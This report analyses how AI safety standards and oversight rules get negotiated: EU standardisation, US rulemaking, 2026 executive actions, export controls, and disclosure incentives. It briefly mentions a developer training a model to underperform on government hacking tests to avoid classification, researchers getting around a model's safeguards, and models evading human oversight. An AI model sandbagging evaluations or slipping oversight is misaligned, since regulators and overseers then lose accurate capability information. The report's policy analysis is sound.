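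The finished text gave its supporters what Hirsch and Shotts call informal agenda power, but here the opponents did the work of rewriting it. The Commission's veto probably helped the opponents, because the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty, and companies would have gained little from a standard it would not cite.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay because they preferred to keep the work at ISO. The evidence doesn't settle this, since the disagreement was real and sincere objections delay the work as much as tactical ones do.

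### Speaking without a vote

EU law gives four interests a right to representation in standards work. ANEC represents consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers, ECOS represents the environment and Small Business Standards represents small firms. These organisations can attend, comment and suggest wording, but they cannot vote.

The EU pays for much of the work of ANEC (€1.37 million a year on average), Small Business Standards (€1.65 million), ECOS (€833,000) and ETUC (€366,000). These sums cover every kind of standard, from toys to machinery. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described collecting feedback and attending the AI meetings as a full-time job.

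Small Business Standards, ANEC and ETUC have no vote, but they can still influence a standard, at least while a working group is writing it, because a group that works by consensus has to deal with a persistent objection whoever makes it. Small Business Standards also convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness.

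Once a draft goes to the national bodies, these organisations depend on persuading people who can vote. A multinational that loses an argument in a working group can try again through several national committees. To do the same, ETUC needs its member unions to have seats on those committees. The Commission reports that fragmented participation at national level weakens all four organisations. They also have no automatic place at ISO and IEC, where many drafts begin.

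### The October 2025 shortcut

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. By autumn 2025 the target had moved to the last quarter of 2026, months after the high-risk duties were due to apply. A presentation to the Council of the European Union attributed the delay to technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus and the many new experts who had never drafted a standard.

The technical boards, which oversee the committees of CEN and CENELEC, first cleared the schedule. On 30 September 2025 they postponed any new AI project that the Commission had not requested, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reported. In mid-October they adopted what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes:

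- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see these drafts "for information and final comments".
- If a draft passed the public enquiry, it could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

The second change moves the procedure towards a closed rule. Anyone can still comment, but once the national bodies have approved a draft, the comments need not affect the text that companies will first use. The change may be smaller in practice than announced, because the calendar in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) still included meetings to resolve comments, with strict time limits.

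The leaders of several AI standards asked to reinstate the consensus process and objected to giving drafts to "handpicked experts", according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that other committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that the working groups would see every draft and that the enquiry remained open to all.

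The new procedure slightly resembles the one Britz and Gersbach recommend, but their small drafting committee was meant to be representative. A group of "already-active" experts will tend to represent those who could afford to take part. The new procedure makes it harder for companies to block a standard by prolonging the discussion. It also weakens ANEC and ETUC, because their influence came mainly from persistence in the working groups.

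EN 18286, the first standard for the Act, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, the subject of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Companies that follow it are now presumed to conform with Article 17, the Act's quality management duty.

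EN 18286 provides little evidence of whether the small drafting group worked, because the standard's draft was already about to enter public enquiry when the boards created the group. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard one of the first building blocks of a larger set, which will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

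The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, moved most of them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

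Starting the duties later makes delay cheaper for companies that would prefer no standard. Suppose meeting the duties costs a company 10 a year with a standard to follow and 15 if it has to work out its own methods. Under the old timetable, a standard that arrived a year after the duties began would have cost the company an extra 5. Under the new one, a standard that arrives in August 2027 instead of August 2026 costs it nothing extra, because the duties won't have started.

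From December 2027 a missing standard becomes expensive again, unless the EU postpones the duties a second time, in which case the company pays nothing for another year. Its expected cost without a standard is 15 multiplied by the chance that the duties apply, which is less than 10 when the chance of a second postponement is above one third. A large company with its own lawyers might need to spend only 12 without a standard, so it would gain from delay if that chance were above one sixth.

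The Omnibus gives companies another reason to want more time. A company that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (Separate rules cover systems for public authorities.) Each month of delay therefore lets companies launch more products that may stay outside the rules for years.

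The new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards appear. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates are better than making the duties wait for the standards, because then anyone able to delay a standard could also have delayed the law. But fixed dates can still be postponed, as the original date of August 2026 was.

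The argument for the postponement is serious. Without standards, a small company has to guess what "acceptable" risk means, and an inspector has little to check its answer against. Kilian (2025) found in *Making digital regulation work* that companies would have about six months to apply the standards before the duties began, but needed at least twelve. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so this is partly an industry view. Still, enforcing the duties in August 2026, with no cited standard and unprepared national authorities, would probably have produced a lot of paperwork and inconsistent decisions.

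This argument shows that companies need a text, but not necessarily one that JTC 21 has agreed by consensus. The legislators also cited the lack of common specifications and guidance as a reason for the postponement, and the Commission could have supplied those itself. The Omnibus now directs the Commission to have such support ready in time. If the Commission promised early in 2027 to write common specifications wherever a standard was still missing, and companies believed it, they would have much less to gain from further delay.

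## Public comment, negotiated rules and private agreements in the United States

A federal agency in the United States can adopt a binding rule without the consent of the companies it regulates, but it has to publish its draft, answer objections and defend the result in court. Agencies have made rules this way since 1946, on subjects including pesticides and railway brakes. In 2026 the federal government set its expectations for the most advanced AI models mostly in private talks with the developers, without using this procedure.

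### Who can propose, amend and refuse a federal rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the ordinary procedure for making federal rules, known as notice and comment. An agency with authority from Congress publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone may then send written comments, including a developer, a charity or a retired engineer. The agency publishes a final rule with its reasons, and courts expect those reasons to answer every significant objection. People the rule harms can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its authority or reasoned badly.

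The agency has the right both to propose a rule and to amend it. Commenters can only try to persuade the agency, and no developer can refuse the final rule, although the threat of a lawsuit gives opponents some leverage. Courts limit the agency's right to amend by requiring the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. An agency that changes its mind about the main point therefore generally has to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

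The public file may be as useful as the right to comment. If a developer writes that a test is impossible, a competitor that already runs it can say so in the same file, and the agency has to address both claims. Courts also generally expect the agency to disclose the technical studies it relied on. Companies can keep trade secrets out of the file, and AI developers could withhold a lot on those grounds. Even so, developers' claims face more scrutiny there than they did in the workshops for the EU's Code, where the organisers reportedly never circulated minutes.

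Negotiated rulemaking adds bargaining before an agency proposes a rule. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 lets the agency set up a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, that includes the agency and represents the interests the rule would significantly affect. Consensus means unanimous agreement among those interests, unless the committee chooses another definition. If the committee agrees on a draft, the agency is supposed to publish it as the proposed rule, as far as its legal duties allow, and ordinary notice and comment follows. If the committee does not agree, the agency writes the proposed rule alone.

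Any member of the committee can suggest text or block a consensus, but the agency can still issue a rule without one. Suppose a developer's preferred level of strictness is 3, a civil society group's is 9, and both expect the agency to set it at 7 if the talks fail. The developer will accept nothing above 7 and the group nothing below it, so they can agree only on the 7 they would have got anyway. Negotiating over strictness alone would therefore be pointless, but negotiation can still help with clauses that both sides would like to improve, such as a cheaper test that catches the same dangerous behaviour.

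The agency doesn't have to adopt what the negotiators agree on. In 1996, companies that service student loans told a federal appeals court that an Education Department official had promised to follow any consensus the negotiators reached, unless there were compelling reasons to depart from it. Judge Richard Posner wrote that such a promise sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated", and the court refused to enforce it. Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument for a closed rule depends on a promise of this kind.

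### Evidence from other industries

The research on these procedures predates AI safety standards, so it applies to them only by analogy. Much of it concerns the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which often regulates large companies that know their factories far better than the agency does. The parallel with AI developers is fairly close, but factories change more slowly than AI systems, and an inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney.

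Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), using the 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed by the end of 1996. At the EPA, which used the procedure most, negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, against about 3 years for comparable ordinary rules. Opponents challenged 6 of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court (50 percent), compared with 26 to 35 percent of its significant rules in general, depending on which rules are counted. Officials had often repeated that 80 percent of EPA rules ended in court, which made negotiation look better than it was.

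Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped design the procedure, replied in 2000 in *Assessing the Assessors*. He disputed Coglianese's measure of how long a rulemaking takes, and calculated that negotiation shortened it by about a third. He also argued that simply counting lawsuits treats a minor complaint, or one that the parties soon settle, like a serious attack on the negotiated terms. Coglianese answered the next year and stood by the original findings. Because there were only a dozen EPA rules, reclassifying two or three of them changes the result considerably. It seems safest to conclude that negotiation doesn't reliably save much time or prevent lawsuits.

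Negotiated rulemaking may do better at sharing information. In a study published in 2000, Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed participants in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rules. Those in the negotiated rules said they had learned more and were happier with the outcome than those in the conventional ones. These are participants' own impressions, though, and people who have spent months negotiating have some reason to view the process favorably.

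Ordinary notice and comment has a different weakness, which is that most comments come from businesses. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Businesses sent about 57 percent of the comments, and public interest groups about 6 percent. The paper compared what commenters asked for with the changes between the proposed and final rules. Agencies tended to move in the direction business wanted, especially when businesses made up a large share of the commenters. Other groups' comments had no detectable effect. Businesses may simply have supplied better facts, and the comparison can't easily separate the effect of good information from that of political influence. The same problem arises with the concessions in the EU's Code.

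Much of the bargaining also takes place before the public sees a proposal. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, published in 2011, Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its proposals, industry groups averaged 84 recorded informal contacts with it per rule, while public interest groups averaged fewer than one. Industry also supplied about four fifths of the later comments. An agency that has settled the main points with one side is unlikely to reopen them, particularly when a big change would require a second round of comments. The researchers could count the informal contacts because the EPA kept a public record of them.

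### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The government was originally going to have 90 days to examine a new model, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, but the signed version gave it 30.

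Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) attributes the shorter period to Sacks, citing an unnamed source. Sacks also secured a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. These private conversations resemble the early contacts at the EPA, except that no public comment period followed.

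The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and to "design a voluntary framework with AI developers". The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. The order gave no role to civil society groups or the public.

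Notice and comment applies to rules with legal force, so the agencies could write a voluntary framework without it. The legal website Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing through the order, because it invoked no statute that allowed it. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short. On paper, a developer that declined would have no other federal duty to submit its model.

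### Nineteen days of export controls

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models: Fable 5, which it had released to the public three days earlier, and the more restricted Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

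The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts. According to the Atlantic Council, the government acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

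In this dispute, it was the government that made claims others couldn't check. Notice and comment would normally have required it to publish its evidence and respond to Anthropic's comments. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's comment procedure and court review provisions. Anthropic could have tried a constitutional claim but chose to comply and negotiate.

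The government eased the controls in stages. Fortune (2026) reported in late June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got access again on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

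These promises are more binding than the voluntary framework because breaking them could take Anthropic's best models off the market. But they apply to only one company, and the Atlantic Council notes that the two sides negotiated them privately, whereas the department explains many of its restrictions in the Federal Register. Other developers can't easily tell from the episode what they would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

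### Did the export controls change the fallback?

The government can gain a lot from a threat it seldom carries out. Suppose a developer most prefers a standard of 2, and refusing to cooperate leaves it with no duties, a standard of 0. It will then accept a standard of up to 4. Now suppose refusing also brings a one-in-three chance of a suspension, which the developer dislikes as much as a standard of 10. Its expected dissatisfaction from refusing doubles from 2 to 4, so it will accept a standard of up to 6.

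This works only if cooperation reduces the risk of suspension. If a developer faces a one-in-three chance whether it cooperates or not, it goes back to accepting nothing above 4. Anthropic said it had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, and that the government still suspended the model. The White House official said Anthropic wouldn't cooperate when it mattered. The government weakened its own threat by keeping the details secret, because other developers needed to know which account was right to judge how much cooperating would reduce their risk.

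Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the threat had some effect. On 26 June it released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been planning an open launch. The paper cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

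But OpenAI had other reasons to agree. Fenwick points out that the government is a major customer for many AI companies, and Reuters reported, via NDTV, that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI would probably have been in a stronger position to refuse the same request before 12 June, though nobody can know how it would have answered.

Strictly speaking, all this does not contradict the order's clause against licensing, though the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it a stark contradiction. The clause provides that nothing in "this section" authorizes compulsory licensing. A later section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers. The difference would probably matter very little to a developer deciding whether to refuse a government request.

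For models with strong hacking abilities, the controls seem to have changed what happens when a developer refuses an agreement. The developer used to have no federal duty, but now runs some risk of a sudden ban. The controls probably have less effect on other subjects, because it would be harder to justify an export ban on a company for having no independent board committee.

Anthropic and OpenAI responded by asking for firmer rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they disliked case-by-case decisions and wanted the administration to codify a process for reviewing new models. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent and fair statutory process. These requests could reflect sincere concern about safety, but they also make commercial sense. In the example above, a developer facing a one-in-three chance of suspension would prefer a guaranteed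 standard of 5, although it would have refused that standard before the threat of suspension.

### A framework that only invited companies have seen

The agencies finished the framework by the beginning of August. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials briefed a handful of invited companies and told them the government would not publish it. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), on the legal website Lawfare, noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether developers that took part could share their models with foreign governments.

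The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews, according to its page *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

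On 30 October the government refused to release the central documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that identify partners the government had cleared for early access to a model.

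There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. A developer that knew exactly which hacking tasks the government would set could train its model to do badly on them to avoid the "covered" label. The government also argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the names of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that a White House spokesperson said even unclassified material should not be "broadcast" to everyone.

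The case for speed is stronger. The agencies produced their framework in about two months. If the Commerce Department had begun an ordinary rulemaking when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the rule would have arrived in 2029, assuming it took as long as the EPA's rules usually did in Coglianese's study. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after that announcement. However, the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency with good cause issue an urgent rule before taking comments, so the need for speed doesn't by itself justify keeping the text secret.

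Most critics of the framework accept that the government should examine powerful models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls such reviews reasonable in principle and suggests publishing the thresholds while keeping the tests classified. Export rules for encryption worked this way for decades. They stated the key lengths that triggered controls, so companies could work out their duties without learning how the government assessed the technology.

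On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups and think tanks asked President Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories included the Center for American Progress and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree about regulation. The coalition accepted that some details might need to stay secret, but warned that sharing the text only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Semafor reported a related worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefing wouldn't volunteer for reviews they knew so little about.

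Outsiders can't propose amendments to clauses they haven't read. They can sue for documents or lobby Congress, but neither gives them a say while the government and developers are still drafting. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither side has to publish the government's findings from a review or say whether a company took part. However, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

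Several commentators have called the arrangement a licensing system, including Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a think tank on the right, does the same. The label is fair if it means that a developer would be unwise to release a powerful model over the government's objection. But licensing systems normally have published criteria and a right of appeal, and this one doesn't appear to have either.

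### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
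- An internal team to check that the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the process and receive the auditors' reports.

Unlike the June framework, the accord is public. It is also voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding". Executives from Amazon, Microsoft and other companies attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They evidently didn't expect a serious penalty for staying out, which is further reason to think the June export controls changed the fallback only for some purposes.

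| | Notice and comment | Negotiated rulemaking | June framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the draft | The agency | A committee, or the agency if it fails | Agencies, with developers | The White House and companies, in private |
| What outsiders can do before adoption | Comment | Seek a seat, then comment | Nothing formal | Nothing formal |
| Who can refuse | Nobody, though courts can strike the rule down | Any member can block consensus, but not the rule | Each developer | Each company |
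| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The accord had no dates. The administration created a task force to follow it up, and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in October that it was telling AI companies to report incidents. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

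| Due by | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Staff of its own assigned to watch over model safety; an outside auditor under contract; a public schedule for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Basic company standards for those controls; if possible, a meeting at which independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The deadlines make it easier to check whether companies keep their promises, such as having an auditor by 31 December. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start up to a month before the minimum standards are due, so some may have little to audit at first. The last commitment is worded more weakly, and a Reuters report in The Standard confirms that the companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the deadline.

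The dates also don't specify how strict the controls must be. If each company writes its own "internal standards", this resembles the earlier example in which the agency lets the developer write the text, but without a legal minimum. Such an arrangement serves the government well only if the developers want nearly the same strictness as it does. An external auditor can report that a company broke its own standard, but the report doesn't make a lax standard stricter.

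The six companies' standards may also become the basis for a future law. The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress gives an agency that job, the companies' standards will probably be the most complete texts available, much as ISO/IEC 42001 was for the European committee on quality management. The agency would have to publish a proposal and invite comments, but by then the developers might have been following their own standards for years.

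## Rules that bring private knowledge into the open

The auditors promised in the September accord will depend partly on what each company chooses to show them. In most of the bargaining so far, developers made claims that nobody could check, and such claims convey only rough information. But Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a seller who can prove the truth will often reveal all of it, including the unflattering parts, even if no law requires it.

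### The unravelling argument

Grossman's example is a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but can't lie about it, because the buyer will count the apples later. A label that reads "at least six apples" should convince the buyer that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. The buyer should assume that a box with no label is empty. A seller who expects the buyer to reason this way prints the true number.

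Milgrom makes the same argument about any interested party that chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, and gives a regulated firm and its regulator as an example. Suppose a test can show that a model's danger is 2, 5 or 8, all equally likely. The agency sets the standard at the danger it expects, and the developer wants the laxest standard possible. The developer can publish the result or withhold it, but can't fake it.

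| Which results developers publish | What the agency infers from silence | Who would gain by publishing too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, the average of all three | A developer that found a 2 |
| 2 | 6.5, the average of 5 and 8 | A developer that found a 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 8 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. By the last row, the agency can infer from the developer's silence that the model is dangerous, and it sets the right standard every time. This developer wants the laxest standard however dangerous the model is, so if it couldn't prove its claims, the agency would have to ignore them.

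People are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple disclosure game. Subjects with private information published good news and withheld bad news. Many of the subjects who had to guess that information were not sceptical enough when it was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The subjects withholding it had predicted this fairly accurately. An agency that deals with a few new frontier models a year gets little of the feedback that would teach it to be sceptical.

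### Where unravelling stops

Publishing a result may harm the developer, for example by revealing a trade secret. Suppose the harm is as bad for the developer as a standard 2 points stricter. A developer that found a 2 still publishes, because a standard of 2 plus the harm is better for it than a standard of 5. The agency now infers an average of 6.5 when a developer stays silent. A developer that found a 5 would gain 1.5 by publishing and lose 2, so it stays silent, as does a developer that found an 8. The agency sets a standard of 6.5 for both, which is 1.5 too strict for the developer that found a 5 and 1.5 too lax for the one that found an 8.

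A more suspicious agency gets more developers to publish at the same cost of publishing. If it assumes from the start that every silent developer found an 8, a developer that found a 5 will publish, because 5 plus the cost of 2 is less than 8. Only developers that found an 8 stay silent, so the agency's assumption is correct.

A developer may also be silent because it never ran the test. Suppose half of all developers haven't run it and the agency can't tell which ones. Those that found a 2 or a 5 still publish, but one that found an 8 can now stay silent without revealing its result. The agency's best guess about a silent developer is 5.75, so the developer with an 8 gets a standard 2.25 points too lax. Milgrom acknowledges that full disclosure requires the buyer to be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". This would be hard for an AI agency, since developers choose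 many of their own tests and outsiders seldom see a complete list.

If the agency can't check a result at all, the unravelling never begins. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's statement that its safeguards are robust is closer to the doctor's claim. Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could accept liability for accidents, but no company could pay for the worst accidents that safety standards are meant to prevent.

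Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The seller then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that everything left out is no better than the worst fact presented. Similarly, if a small agency reading a long model report doesn't find a test it expected, it can assume the result was no better than the worst one reported.

### Strict defaults

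An agency can write this suspicion into a standard instead of relying on its officials for it. In the example where half the developers are untested, suppose the law sets strictness at 8 by default and lowers it for any developer that proves its model is less dangerous. Developers whose tests showed a danger of 2 or 5 will then publish their results, and a developer whose tests showed an 8 gains nothing by hiding them.

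The strict default also gives developers more reason to test. Without the default, a developer that runs the test publishes a 2 or a 5 and hides an 8, which lowers its expected standard from 5.75 to 4.25. With the default, testing lowers the expected standard from 8 to 5, so the reduction doubles from 1.5 to 3.

The drawback of a strict default is that developers who can't run the test get a standard that is usually too strict. Measured by average squared error, the default is better for the agency if it leads at least 45 percent of the untested developers to run the test. A strict default therefore suits a test that is cheap and widely available much better than one that hardly anyone is qualified to run.

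The EU's Code already contains defaults of this kind, including its rule on external evaluation before release. According to the text reproduced by Zacherl, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the reasoning that each version writes out before answering. This duty does not apply if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable comparison model. The Code's security commitment also does not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can download.

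These exemptions give a developer with a fairly harmless model a reason to show that it is harmless, but they work only if someone else checks the evidence. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, Pour Demain and others complain in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

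### The instruments compared

Laws and codes now use several ways of getting information out of developers.

| Instrument | What it reveals | Who receives it | When | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public frameworks and model reports (California) | How the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks | Everyone, minus redactions | Model reports by release; frameworks reviewed yearly | Nobody routinely, but false statements are illegal |
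| Capability forecasts (EU Code) | When the company expects to pass a higher risk tier | The AI Office | About a week before release at the latest | The AI Office, once it sees what happens |
| Internal-use summaries (California) | Risks from models the company uses itself | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Nobody routinely |
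| Incident reports (three states) | Serious accidents | State agencies | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | The agency that receives them |
| Whistleblower channels | Dangers and violations that staff notice | The AI Office, or a state's attorney general | At any time | Whoever investigates |
| Outside audits (Illinois) | Whether the company follows the law and its own framework | State agencies in full, the public in summary | Yearly from 2028 | The auditor |
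| Government testing | What a model can do | The testing agency, which may publish | When the agency gets access | The agency itself |

### Frameworks, model reports and forecasts

SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish their safety frameworks, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that the bill set no particular standard for these disclosures. Developers had to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage risks, so a company could comply with a document that contained little detail.

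Two of the bill's less noticed clauses address the conditions for unravelling. One bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Grossman's argument implies that a ban on lying achieves much of what a disclosure law would, provided that readers treat silence as bad news. The other clause lets a developer black out trade secrets and security details, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, which they could not do if the developer left it out without saying so.

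Signatories of the Code give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks without redactions. Firms that build on a developer's model have a separate right to information about its capabilities and limits, normally within 14 days of asking. This right is probably the most useful part of the Code for those firms.

The framework must also contain a forecast. For each risk where a signatory has defined tiers for its models, Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires it to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the signatory must explain its assumptions. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and send it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The forecast replaces a little of the early warning that the AI Office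 lost when the drafters dropped the early assessment of unreleased models.

Nobody can verify a forecast when it arrives, but the AI Office can record a company's forecasts and later compare them with what happened. A single surprise is weak evidence that the company forecasts badly or dishonestly. But if it gives each of five separate developments a 10 percent chance and three of them happen, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because an honest and accurate forecaster would do that badly less than 1 percent of the time. This calculation assumes the five developments are independent, which makes the evidence against the company look stronger, since one breakthrough can raise several risks at once. The company also defines the tiers, so it could set the next one far beyond what its models can currently do.

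Outsiders may never see the forecasts. The Code asks signatories to publish only summarised versions of their frameworks, and only "as necessary".

### California's confidential summaries

Often only a developer's own staff can use its most capable AI models. SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such internal use. The developer must also describe in its framework how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

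The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. They let the state learn about a model before the public does, as legislators could not while Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic announced that model after six weeks of internal use, and a developer can easily start using a model and release it between two quarterly summaries.

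The office also has little to compare a summary with. The committee's analysis mentions no power to inspect the full assessment, and by then the bill no longer required audits. An emergency official who reads that the company found no serious risk can't tell whether it tested thoroughly, tested briefly or described a worrying result in reassuring language. The ban on false statements should deter lies, but a company can still leave a great deal out of a summary without saying anything false.

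### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

Incident reports cover events that people outside the developer may also have noticed. In California, members of the public can also report incidents to the state, so a victim may contradict a developer that stays silent.

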